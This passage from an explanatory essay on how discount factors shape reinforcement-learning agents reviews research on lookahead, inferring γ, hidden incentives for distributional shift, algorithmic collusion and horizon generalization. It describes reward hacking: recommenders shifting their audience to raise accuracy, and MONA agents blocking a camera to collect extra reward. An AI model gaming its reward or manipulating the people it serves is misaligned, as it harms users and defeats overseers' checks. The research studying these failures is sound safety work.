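In a further experiment that supports this, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward once γᵗ fell below 0.05. At γ = 0.95, that happens at step 59 of an episode that can last 1,000 steps. The late rewards barely affected the score, but they encouraged the opposite of the behaviour the early steps required. The corrected version beat standard PPO by a large margin in 10 of the 12 cases.

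An agent trained at γ = 0.95 can thus learn a great deal from events hundreds of steps into an episode. This doesn't mean that it learned to act for the sake of those events, because the discounting inside Q still limits how much credit an early action receives for a late reward. The missing weight changes how much the network learns from its late actions, and because the same network also chooses the early actions, that learning can affect its early behaviour.

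### When no policy is best for a given γ

The missing weight may do no harm if the agent stores a separate choice for every state, as in a table. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that training without the weight can still reach the best policy in that setting, if the values and the workings of the environment are known exactly. Intuitively, a positive weight changes how fast the agent learns in a state but not which action it learns to prefer. The problem in the example with A and B arose because both states had to share one parameter.

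Large networks also share parameters across states, which can leave the agent with no optimal policy at a given γ. In a task that never ends, an optimal policy is usually defined as one with the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can represent every policy. Naik and colleagues point out that under function approximation, where a limited set of parameters replaces a table with an entry for every state, usually none of the policies the agent can represent meets this definition.

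Suppose a vacuum cleaner's network can't distinguish two corridors. Turning left is worth 3 in the first corridor and nothing in the second, while turning right is worth nothing in the first and 2 in the second. A policy that always turns left is better than one that always turns right in the first corridor, but worse in the second. Ranking the two policies requires deciding how much weight to give each corridor, and γ doesn't determine those weights.

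Naik and colleagues consider several ways of weighting states. Weighting them by how likely the agent is to start there gives undue importance to the beginning of a task that never ends, and the agent may never return to those states. Weighting them by how often the agent visits them gives the average reward, which, as noted earlier, ranks policies the same way at every γ. Letting γ approach 1 also leads to average reward. With an arbitrary fixed set of weights, γ could still affect the ranking, but the designer would have to supply those weights as extra information about the task.

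Naik and colleagues conclude that researchers should maximise average reward directly in tasks that never end. Their formal argument does not apply to episodic tasks, because all policies can be ranked by their total reward over an episode. But they add that tasks with extremely long episodes are only nominally episodic.

Two algorithms that train a network with discounting in a never-ending task can therefore make different trade-offs between states, even with the same γ and rewards. The agent may look patient in states that strongly influenced training and impatient in others. A single discount factor inferred from its behaviour would then describe it poorly, even if training had worked as intended.

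### Short lookahead without impatience

Planning for the distant future may also require much less computation than the length of a task suggests. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 deterministic environments taken from Atari games, other video-game levels and grid puzzles, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They listed every state of each environment, sometimes tens of millions, to compute exact values.

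They then asked what would happen if an agent tried each available action and assumed that it would behave completely at random afterwards. Choosing the action with the highest value under that assumption turned out to be optimal throughout 104 of the 155 environments. The result was closely related to where deep reinforcement learning succeeds:

| Is one step of lookahead, followed by random play, enough? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
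| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

In the 15 environments where PPO succeeded although one step was not enough, a few steps of lookahead sufficed.

A simple task makes this less surprising. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between a right and a wrong action, and each right one adds 1 to a payment at the end. If the agent starts with the right action and plays randomly afterwards, it can expect a payment of 1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5. If it starts with the wrong one, it can expect 4.5. The agent can therefore identify the better action with one step of lookahead, even though the payment arrives only after the tenth choice.

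If the agent is rewarded only for getting all ten choices right, the same method needs a great many trials to detect any difference between the two actions, because random play after a correct first choice succeeds only once in 512 attempts. Laidlaw and colleagues combine lookahead and sampling in one number, H = k + log_A m, where k is the number of steps of exhaustive lookahead, A is the number of available actions, and m is the number of random continuations needed to evaluate each sequence of k actions.

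Laidlaw and colleagues call H the "effective horizon", a name many other papers give to 1/(1−γ), but the two quantities are largely unrelated. They set γ = 1 in all their calculations, which makes 1/(1−γ) infinite, while H is often much smaller than the episode length. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a rival measure, which is how many steps ahead an agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. Estimates of PPO's training time based on this measure were typically off by a factor of about 100,000, compared with 31 for estimates based on H. H probably does better because random continuations include rewards far beyond the steps that the agent searches exhaustively.

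An agent can therefore have a small lookahead depth and still be completely patient. The task with ten choices also shows that some behaviour reveals little about γ. All the money arrives at the same moment, so discounting reduces the value of both first actions by the same proportion, and the right action is better at every γ above 0. An observer who saw the agent work steadily towards a payment ten steps away could conclude only that it was not completely myopic.

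These results cover deterministic environments with a limited set of actions, and H does not account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. The results concern how hard it is to *find* a good policy. An agent may fail to pursue a distant reward because random exploration never reached it, and an observer could easily mistake this for impatience.

### Inferring a discount factor from behaviour

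Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. Most methods assume a value for the discount factor, γ. If γ is also unknown, different combinations of rewards and γ can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a robot passes up one unit of nearby dirt for two units on a rug ten steps later. If dirt is all it values, its γ is above 0.933. If it values the dirt on the rug at 3 for some other reason, γ = 0.9 would explain the same choice, because 3 × 0.9¹⁰ is about 1.05, which is more than the nearby dirt's value of 1.

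Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, try to overcome this by observing several experts. They assume that the experts pursue the same reward and differ only in their discount factors, and that the observer knows how the environment responds to actions.

One method applies to experts who always take the best action. It searches for rewards and discount factors that make each expert's policy optimal and as distinct as possible from the alternatives. For three experts in a small test task, it returned discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but did not match the true values. A straightforward extension of an older method did worse and could assign the same discount factor to experts who behaved differently.

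The other method applies to experts who choose partly at random and favour an action more strongly the more valuable it is. Their action probabilities show how much better one action is than another, which a choice alone does not. Each additional expert also adds more equations than unknowns. With ten states and four actions, for example, each adds 40 equations and 10 unknowns.

Even so, two experts were not enough in the small test task. Yao and colleagues tried pairs of discount factors on a fine grid, and for every pair they found a reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour exactly. About 40% of these reward functions led to large errors in new tasks. With three experts, only the correct combination of discount factors on the grid could reproduce the experts' behaviour in each of the three environments they tested.

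A researcher who has trained an agent is in a better position than such an observer in one way, because the researcher knows the reward used in training. But the agent may have learned a different goal, in which case a calculation based on the training reward could give the wrong discount factor. Training several agents at different values of γ would provide the extra experts. It would help only if they all learned the same goal, and that is part of what the researcher wants to find out. (Choice tests on language models face a similar difficulty, since a model may value the offered outcomes in unexpected ways.)

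Attitudes to risk can also mislead the observer. *Decoupling Time and Risk* describes a grid with six possible targets, each with its own delay and gamble. The second target pays 70 or nothing after three steps, and the fifth pays 70 or 20 after nine steps, with equal chances in both cases. An agent with a constant γ and no aversion to risk picks the fifth target only if γ is above about 0.96, and so gives a reward nine steps away at least 69% of its full weight.

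One of the agents in the paper also picks the fifth target, but it gives that delay a weight of only 10%. It is moderately averse to risk, and it passes over the nearer targets because they might yield little or no reward. An observer who assumed it was indifferent to risk would greatly overestimate its patience.

### Telling impatience from poor foresight

An agent can appear to discount the future even when it doesn't. In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson model perfectly patient agents who estimate future rewards through mental simulations that are noisy but right on average. Knowing that any single simulation may be wrong, the agent combines it with its prior, which is what it would have expected without the simulation. The noisier the simulation, the more the agent relies on the prior.

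If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the agent's average estimate is

D(t) × true value + [1 − D(t)] × prior mean, with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

In the basic version of the model, α is the variance that each step of delay adds, divided by the variance of the prior. Suppose most places in a house are clean, so the robot vacuum's prior mean is close to zero, and α = 0.15. For the rug ten steps away, D is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The robot values the two units there at 0.8 on average, so it usually takes the one unit it can see. An observer would conclude that its γ was below 0.933, although the robot would have waited if it had been certain the dirt was there.

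Jiang and colleagues give a similar reason for planning with a lower γ when the agent's model is inaccurate, but here the caution arises in the agent's own estimates and γ is unchanged.

At long delays, D(t) falls more slowly than the weight given by a constant discount factor. A constant γ that matched D(t) at ten steps would give a reward 100 steps away 0.01% of its weight, whereas D(100) is 6%. An agent's choices at several delays could therefore rule out a constant γ, but they couldn't show that the agent has poor foresight, because an agent with a genuine hyperbolic time preference follows the same formula and would make the same choices on average.

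To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change what the agent can foresee while leaving the delays and rewards alone, or the reverse. Gabaix and Laibson predict that their agents will discount less when they have more relevant experience or more time to think, and more when something else occupies their attention. Impatience alone gives no reason for such changes. For a trained agent, the model suggests comparisons like these:

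| Change in the test | If the agent is impatient | If it is patient but has poor foresight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give it an accurate forecast of the later reward and a route to it | It still takes the smaller, sooner reward | It switches to the larger, later one |
| Let it search longer before choosing | Its choice stays the same once its forecast is accurate | It waits more often as its forecasts improve |
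| Lengthen an uneventful wait with a certain outcome | It gives up the later reward at some delay | It keeps waiting |
| Put the same reward in a setting where distant rewards are usually large | Its choice stays the same if it can see the reward accurately | It values the later reward more, because its prior is higher |

The experimenter should keep the agent's parameters fixed during these tests. Further training would improve its forecasts, but it would also apply the training discount again and could change the preference being tested. Only agents that plan when they act can search longer. For a network that maps observations straight to actions, the experimenter can supply better information or start the agent partway along the route, to check whether it had never learned the way.

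Gabaix and Laibson's agents sometimes reverse their preferences as a reward comes closer, but they don't want to bind themselves in advance, because their problem is imperfect foresight and not a lack of self-control. An agent with a constant γ also has no use for commitment, because its preferences never reverse merely because time passes. An agent with hyperbolic time preferences that foresees its own reversals, however, may accept a loss to remove the tempting option. Refusing to commit is therefore evidence against hyperbolic impatience, but it doesn't show whether an agent has poor foresight or the constant discounting that most training algorithms use.

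## Experiments in which agents trained to ignore the future act for it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small task that tests whether agents trained at γ = 0 still regularly accept less reward now for more later. Several training methods produced agents that did. These agents are counterexamples to the view that the training discount factor sets a learned agent's planning horizon.

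Krueger and colleagues were concerned about systems such as news recommenders. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, but also by changing its audience, for example by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a program's input data caused by its own outputs. The idea comes from a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. Driving readers away raises the score only later, so a designer might hope to prevent it by training at γ = 0. The experiments test whether this safeguard works.

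### A game against one's own past

The task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous choice. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent can't observe its previous choice. In the main experiments its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting.

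Defecting gives 1/2 more reward on the current step than cooperating, in both rows of the table. But cooperating now raises the next step's reward by 1, whatever the agent does then. Cooperating therefore changes the discounted return by γ − 1/2, which is positive only when γ is above 1/2, a discount horizon of more than two steps. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2.

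At γ = 0, the best policy is to defect every time. An agent that keeps cooperating has a revealed discount of at least 1/2. Poor foresight can't explain this, because an agent that failed to see the later benefit would defect.

### Selection among myopic learners

Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Agents trained with this algorithm alone at γ = 0 almost always learned to defect, as the simple view predicts.

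They then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. Each learner plays its own copy of the game and updates its policy with REINFORCE at γ = 0. Every T steps, the program ranks the learners by their reward on the last step alone, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and then makes small random changes to every learner's learning rate.

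Every learner was still completely myopic, yet these populations often ended up cooperating. Cooperation was more common in large populations (the largest had 1,000 learners), which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy. It was also more common when T was small, because frequent copying more often counteracts the learners' own drift towards defection.

One possible explanation is that the copying favours learners that do well over a longer period. But cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when the program compares learners after every step. Suppose a learner cooperated with probability q on the last step and cooperates with probability p on this one. Its expected reward is

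−1/2 + q − p/2.

When REINFORCE adjusts p, the previous step is over and q is fixed, so the algorithm lowers p. The copying step compares different learners, and those that cooperate often now usually did so on the previous step too. If p = q, the expected reward is −1/2 + p/2, which rises with p. Picking the learners with the highest reward on a single step can therefore favour cooperators, although no part of the program adds up rewards over time.

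Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the program copies it over another learner. On the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 because the last move in its own copy of the game was to cooperate. The original defector earns −1/2, so the program overwrites it with a copy of the new one, leaving two defectors. On the following step, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and the program starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

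A longer time scale can also produce cooperation by itself. Krueger and colleagues showed this by replacing the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE, an outer loop that adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the last T rewards. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. At T = 1, the sum includes the reward an agent loses by cooperating but not the reward it gains. Over a longer interval, an agent that always cooperates loses T/2 and gains T − 1 before the interval ends, which is a net gain when T exceeds 2.

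The effect also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In a companion test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is 0 for each. Guessing more than 0.5 for the second number increases the expected squared error now, but makes the first number easy to predict on the next step by setting it to exactly 0. The program almost never learned to guess this way under ordinary training, but often did when population-based training was added around the same learner.

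### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning at γ = 0 sometimes led to cooperation without an outer loop. The agent estimated the value of each action as the average reward that action had earned so far. It picked the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

The paper's main text shows five runs, and in three of them the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The appendix covers 30 runs, including those five, and reports a lower rate, with 10 of the 30 agents mostly cooperating. Only 7 of the other 25 agents did so.

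The result also depends on a special starting point, according to the appendix. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one invented memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and set its first "previous choice" to cooperation. Agents without this kind of start always learned to defect, but those with it could keep cooperating, and cooperation still persisted when runs were lengthened from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

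The agent cooperates because its estimates average over periods in which it behaved differently. While it is mostly cooperating, occasional random defections usually earn 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting until it exceeds the one for cooperating. The agent then switches to defecting, but from the second defection on it mostly earns −1/2. The estimate for defecting soon falls below the one for cooperating, and the agent switches back. Because cooperation tends to follow cooperation and many defections follow other defections, cooperating looks better than it is at any single step.

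The published figures fit this account. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07. Given the rewards in the table, cooperating averages −0.07 if 93% of cooperative choices came straight after cooperation, and defecting averages −0.07 if 43% of defections did. An agent with these two shares cooperates on 86% of steps, within the range Krueger and colleagues observed.

This agent gives no weight to the next reward, although its choices would suggest a discount factor of at least 1/2. Its behaviour also depends on continued learning. Freezing the estimates would make the agent always prefer whichever action had the highest estimate at that moment.

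A theorem helps explain why the agent never settles on full cooperation. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study environments where the outcome of an action can depend on the agent's policy. They prove that an agent that learns action values can't converge to a policy unless it is ratifiable, meaning that each action the policy takes is the best one available to an agent with that policy. Constant cooperation isn't ratifiable when only immediate reward counts, because a steady cooperator would earn more by defecting. The game differs slightly from their setting, since rewards depend on the agent's last choice rather than its policy, but the same reasoning applies.

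*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly instead of only learning the values of actions. Population-based training does this when it ranks whole learners, so it can favour cooperation where a myopic learner that evaluates individual actions wouldn't.

### The same mechanism with two players

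*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) reports a similar cycle between two separate Q-learners. Each player has two dollars and chooses whether to keep them or invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money pays 2 − g more than investing it, whatever the other player does. The players have no memory of earlier rounds, so neither can reward or punish the other. Even so, in simulations with large g, both invested most of the time, with intermittent spells of defection.

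As in the game against oneself, the players' choices become correlated. While both are investing, each learns the value of investing with a partner who also invests. If one starts keeping the money, the other soon does the same, and both then learn that keeping it brings low rewards.

The simulations used γ = 0.9, so they don't replicate the result at γ = 0. But Banchio and Mantegazza also analyse a continuous-time approximation in which both players start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then last if the random exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 0.67 for g = 1.8. The discount factor does not appear in this condition, and their model allows γ = 0. Even below the threshold, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection. Krueger and colleagues' agents were also sensitive to how they started.

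Banchio and Mantegazza show that the cycles disappear if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. One way to do this is to tell each player what the other action would have earned. The same remedy should work in the game against oneself, because an agent that saw both possible rewards after each step would always see that defection earns 1/2 more.

### Swapping environments

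Krueger and colleagues propose a different remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every step they rotate to the next copy. A learner that cooperates still gives up reward, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so under population-based training, cooperating improves a competitor's rank.

Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in populations of 10 learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiment, no run with context swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour. These results also support the explanations above, because cooperation largely disappeared once the learner that gave up reward to cooperate no longer got the benefit.

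The method did not work in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender puts an article in the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users grow more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interests them, and seeing a type of article increases their interest in that type. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

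The audience in this simulation changes under any recommender, so Krueger and colleagues tested whether population-based training would make it change more. With 20 learners and copying based on accuracy every ten steps, predictions improved faster, users' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Greater accuracy could itself cause more audience change, so they also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, the audience changed less under population-based training than under ordinary training, and above 60% it changed more.

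The simulation is weaker evidence about time preference than the game. A recommender never measurably gives up accuracy now for accuracy later, so its choices don't imply a minimum γ. The simulation does show that selection on a short-term score can increase a side effect that raises later scores.

With population-based training, context swapping had no clear effect on how the audience changed. Without it, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the site diverge. After a few hundred steps, each copy typically has only one type of user left, so a recommender that rotates between copies faces a different task each time. The problem would be at least as serious outside simulations, where a company can't easily find many identical groups of customers.

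### What selection could do outside the game

Krueger and colleagues' counterexamples show that training at γ = 0 can fail to make agents short-sighted, but not how often it fails. The policies have only one parameter or two estimates, the benefit of cooperating is certain and arrives one step later, and the researchers designed the task to make a far-sighted strategy easy to find. In a larger task, few learners might make a useful sacrifice, and its benefit might arrive too late or be too noisy for selection to act on.

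Short training horizons have also worked as intended. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) simulate an agent that is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Agents did this when their optimisation horizon was long enough, but not when it was one step.

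The one-step agents could still complete the task because Farquhar and colleagues gave them extra reward for moves that an overseer would expect to be useful later. Value iteration computed the agents' policies directly, so no outer loop could favour agents with better long-run results.

Myopic training also removed two-step strategies in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with language models. In one of these tasks, however, the unwanted strategy came back when they had a frozen model complete the task after the agent's action and used the result as the overseer's score. The agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but that reward now depended on later consequences. A training run can therefore have γ = 0 and still favour actions for their delayed effects, even without selection among agents.

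The game is hard to apply directly to a language model that has already been trained. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes doing so but points out that the game is meant to evaluate learning algorithms, not finished models. Someone would have to communicate the goal to the model, and a model that cooperated might only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws on the original experiment in asking whether an AI's goals could extend beyond a training episode.)

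Developers also select agents by hand, for example by training several, scoring each over full episodes and keeping the best. In the Q-learning experiment, the cooperative agents averaged about −0.07 per step and the others about −0.47. If one run in three leads to cooperation, an engineer who trains five agents and keeps the highest scorer will get a cooperator 87% of the time, even though all five trained at γ = 0. With REINFORCE, the same procedure would rarely make a difference because almost every run ends in defection.

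Tuning γ can work in the same way when engineers score the candidates on undiscounted reward, as Amit and colleagues did. The learning algorithm may count reward from only the next few steps, but the engineers keep whichever agent does best over the whole episode. This selection is weaker than population-based training, which copies learned parameters many times during a run, because a developer who chooses once among finished agents can only pick from the behaviours that training has already produced.

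## Whether agents trained on short tasks can handle longer ones

In the game against one's own past, the benefit of cooperating comes just one step later. Many real tasks last hundreds of steps, and developers often can't train on tasks as long as the ones they care about. If γ limited how far ahead an agent can plan, an agent trained only on short tasks should fail on tasks much longer than its discount horizon. Some agents do fail this way, but others don't, and agents trained with the same γ can differ widely.

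### From near goals to far ones

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies goal-conditioned agents, which receive a target state along with each observation and are rewarded only for being in that state. A policy meets the paper's strict definition of horizon generalization if being optimal for all start-goal pairs closer together than some threshold implies that it is optimal for all pairs, however far apart.

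They derive this from a second property, planning invariance. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is in its dock, and the best path to the kitchen runs through the hallway. The best first move towards the kitchen is then also the best first move towards the hallway. A policy is invariant to planning if it takes the same action when given the final goal as when given a waypoint that a planner has chosen along the way. The argument from near goals to far ones then goes like this:

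1. The robot takes the best action towards every goal less than 10 steps away, wherever it starts.
2. Somebody gives it a goal 18 steps away. A point on the best path lies 9 steps away, and the robot already takes the best first action when that point is its goal.
3. Because the policy is invariant to planning, it takes the same action when given the distant goal. That action is correct, since the point lies on the best path.
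4. The same reasoning applies after every step, so the robot takes the best action towards every goal less than 20 steps away. Repeating the argument extends this to 40 steps, then 80, and so on.

After ten doublings, the range exceeds 10,000 steps. The robot only ever has to compute its next action, so a small lookahead depth is enough here too.

Without the invariance, an agent that performs well on nearby goals won't necessarily reach more distant ones. Myers and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that acts optimally towards every goal up to some distance but takes a wrong action towards a goal one step further away, so its behaviour at short range would not reveal the flaw.

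### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

To get the invariance, an agent can learn how far apart places are and take whichever action most reduces the distance to its goal. The distances have to be consistent with each other. If the dock is 4 steps from the hallway and the hallway is 6 steps from the kitchen, the kitchen can't be more than 10 steps from the dock, because the robot could always go through the hallway. This is the triangle inequality:

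d(dock, kitchen) ≤ d(dock, hallway) + d(hallway, kitchen).

A quasimetric is a distance that obeys this rule but may depend on the direction of travel. The robot might take 6 steps to drop over a sill into the kitchen and 15 to return to the hallway by another route.

Now suppose that the training data contains trips from the dock to the hallway and from the hallway to the kitchen, but none from the dock to the kitchen. An ordinary network has to guess the missing distance. It might produce 25, although its estimates for the two legs add up to 10, and the robot might set off in the wrong direction as a result. Engineers can build a quasimetric network so that its outputs obey the inequality for any input, even before training. Once it has learned the two legs, its estimate for the whole trip can't exceed 10. (It could still be too low, since the inequality only sets an upper limit.)

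If the hallway is on the best path to the goal, with 4 steps before it and 6 after, the whole trip takes 10 steps. One step towards the hallway leaves 3 steps to the hallway and 9 to the goal, so it shortens both trips equally. This is why choosing actions by a quasimetric can produce planning invariance.

The distance that Myers and colleagues use depends on γ. They add up the agent's chances of being at the goal at each future time, weighting a time t steps away by γᵗ. They then divide the sum for an agent that starts at the goal by the sum for an agent that starts at the current state. The distance is the logarithm of this ratio under the policy that makes it smallest. If nothing is random and the shortest path takes n steps, the ratio is 1/γⁿ and the distance is n·log(1/γ). At γ = 0.9, each step adds about 0.105.

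Taking the logarithm makes a wrong move much easier to detect when the goal is far away. Suppose the robot makes a wrong move that adds two steps to its route. At γ = 0.9, this lowers the discounted value of reaching the goal by 0.19 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.07 for a goal 10 steps away but only 0.000005 for one 100 steps away. A network that estimates values could easily miss the second difference. The logarithmic distance grows by 0.21 in both cases. The shortest path is best at every γ between 0 and 1, so a low γ can make distant goals hard to learn about without changing which route is best.

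### How far the generalization reaches

Myers and colleagues first tested the idea in a maze small enough to store a distance for every pair of places. The data came from random walks of 50 steps, and only 14% of start–goal pairs occurred together in the same walk. Policies based on the raw travel times did worse on distant goals. If the estimated distance between two places was longer than a detour through a third, the researchers then replaced it with the length of the detour, and they repeated this until no estimate changed. With the corrected distances, the policy generalized almost perfectly.

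Later experiments with neural networks compared three methods. CMD-1 uses a quasimetric network. Contrastive reinforcement learning (contrastive RL) learns which future states tend to follow an action, and can use several kinds of network. Soft actor-critic is a standard algorithm that estimates discounted values. The measure of generalization was η, the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps when the distance to the goal doubles.

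| Task | Training | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, stored distances | 3,000 random walks of 50 steps | 1,000 random start–goal pairs | Near-perfect generalization after correcting the distances |
| Maze, neural networks, γ = 0.9 | Short trips | Increasingly distant goals | η about 0.8 for CMD-1 and about 0.5 for contrastive RL using straight-line distances between learned encodings |
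| Simulated four-legged robot | Goals within 10 m | Goals inside and beyond that range, including 20 m | Some generalization, but no method was perfect |
| Four-legged robot in a winding maze, and a humanoid robot | Goals within 10 m | Goals up to 50 m away | Higher η for CMD-1 than for contrastive RL in both |

An agent with η = 0.8 that always reaches goals at its training distance would reach 51% of goals eight times as far away. With η = 0.5, it would reach 12.5%. Myers and colleagues treat 0.5 as a critical value because they add up success rates over all distances. At η = 0.5, each doubling of distance halves the success rate but doubles the range of distances included, so the total grows without limit, and they describe the agent's reach as infinite. Such an agent would still be unreliable at long range, since even with η = 0.8 the success rate after ten doublings would be about 11%.

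In the maze, contrastive RL did worst with a general-purpose network that has no built-in measure of distance. That network also benefited more when a planner supplied waypoints, as the theory predicts. A policy that moved at random was the exception, because waypoints made no difference to it. It was perfectly invariant to planning, but it was poor at reaching even nearby goals, so it had no skill to extend to longer tasks.

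In another experiment, researchers trained agents on recorded 10-step walks in a long S-shaped maze, using γ = 0.9, which gives a discount horizon of 10 steps. They then tested the agents on goals more than 100 steps away. Two agents with the same data, γ and learning rule generalized to different degrees because their networks calculated distance differently, so no one could have predicted from γ alone which would get further.

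Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action should also generalize in this way, given enough data, because each update passes value back from one state to the one before. Generalizing is harder when a network has to estimate values for pairs it has never seen. Myers and colleagues limit their claim to goal-reaching tasks. Planning invariance for an arbitrary reward function doesn't necessarily produce horizon generalization.

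### When distant goals make an agent worse

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training agents directly on distant goals to improve their long-range performance can make them worse at reaching nearby goals.

The agents learn from recordings without labelled goals, so a standard technique called hindsight relabelling supplies them. The program picks a moment in a recording, notes the action taken there, and treats a later state from the same recording as the goal the action was meant to reach. In imitation learning, the policy then learns to predict the recorded action from the current state and this goal.

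Here γ determines how far ahead in the recording the program picks each goal. It picks the state k steps later with probability proportional to γᵏ, so in a long enough recording the average goal is 10 steps ahead at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps ahead at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, every later state in the recording is equally likely. The imitation learner receives no reward, so γ only sets the mix of near and distant goals it trains on, not how much it values later reward.

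The two uses of γ are mathematically related. If the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at the goal, the discounted return is proportional to the chance of finding it there at a random time drawn from the same distribution. An agent that maximises return picks actions that raise this chance, whereas an imitator copies what the recorded agent did.

Distant goals are harder to reach however a policy was trained, so poor results on them wouldn't show that training had damaged the policy. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using a perfect planner, which gave each policy a series of subgoals a fixed number of steps away. Only the training goals varied, while the overall task and the distance to each subgoal stayed the same. In tasks such as moving two, three or four cubes into place, imitation policies got much worse as their training goals became more distant. Policies trained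 with reinforcement learning declined less, and how much less depended on the learning objective and the type of policy.

The explanation is that a distant goal often gives little information about what to do next. Suppose recordings show three cubes being moved into place in any of six orders, all equally common. A goal taken from a few seconds later might show the red cube in the gripper, which settles which cube to pick up. A goal taken from the end shows all three in place, so the first move could be to any of them. Mistakes that the recorded agent later corrected have a similar effect, because good and bad first moves then lead to the same final state. Zhou and colleagues prove that the information a future state gives about the current action never increases as the delay grows, provided that the recorded behaviour depended only on the current state.

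Since one network handles goals at all distances, learning to ignore uninformative distant goals can also make it ignore informative nearby ones. To test this, the researchers compared how much the policy's action changed after a small change in the goal and after a small change in the current state. The goal's share of this sensitivity fell as training goals became more distant, even when the test goal was close. Mixing random, unrelated goals into training also reduced the goal's share, and worsened the performance of every algorithm they tried.

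For one common kind of reinforcement learning, they also prove a limit on how much the policy can depend on the goal:

average of D² ≤ (average of Δ²)/(8α²) + I.

D measures how much the trained policy differs from the recorded behaviour with the goal ignored. I is the information that the goal gives about the action, and Δ is the difference in value between the best and worst recorded actions. A larger α keeps the policy closer to the recordings. An imitator has only the I term. Reinforcement learning adds the Δ term, which helps explain why it handles longer tasks better, although Δ also shrinks with distance when γ is below 1.

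Raising γ can therefore make training goals less informative when γ is used to pick them, but it preserves the value differences between actions at long range when γ is used to weight reward. In the earlier example of a move that wastes two steps on the way to a goal 100 steps away, the loss in value rises from 0.000005 at γ = 0.9 to 0.007 at γ = 0.99. The γ reported for a goal-reaching agent is hard to interpret without knowing which way it was used.

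Zhou and colleagues' remedy uses a teacher policy that trains only on nearby goals. A second policy trains on goals at all distances and is also trained to match how the teacher responds to changes in the current state. Adding this matching raised success from 4% to 30% in the three-cube environment. When the task was to move only one of the three cubes, success rose from 18% to 74%. With four cubes, success reached only 3% on the full set of tasks.

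The benchmark results also show the limits of quasimetric methods. One such method, QRL, succeeded 86% of the time in a large maze with a simple moving point, but 14% of the time when a four-legged robot had to cross a giant maze, and at most 5% in the cube tasks. The benchmark doesn't restrict training to nearby goals, so it doesn't test horizon generalization. But the results suggest that consistent distances are not enough when a task involves a complicated body or several objects.

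### Networks that learned to plan

The agents described so far were told where to go, and some had networks designed around distances. The Sokoban agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) had neither advantage. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's network has no built-in method for simulating future moves, but it has a memory laid out like the puzzle grid, which it updates three times before each move. After a billion steps of training on levels with four boxes, it solved 99% of new levels of the same kind. With seven boxes on a grid of the same size, its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version.

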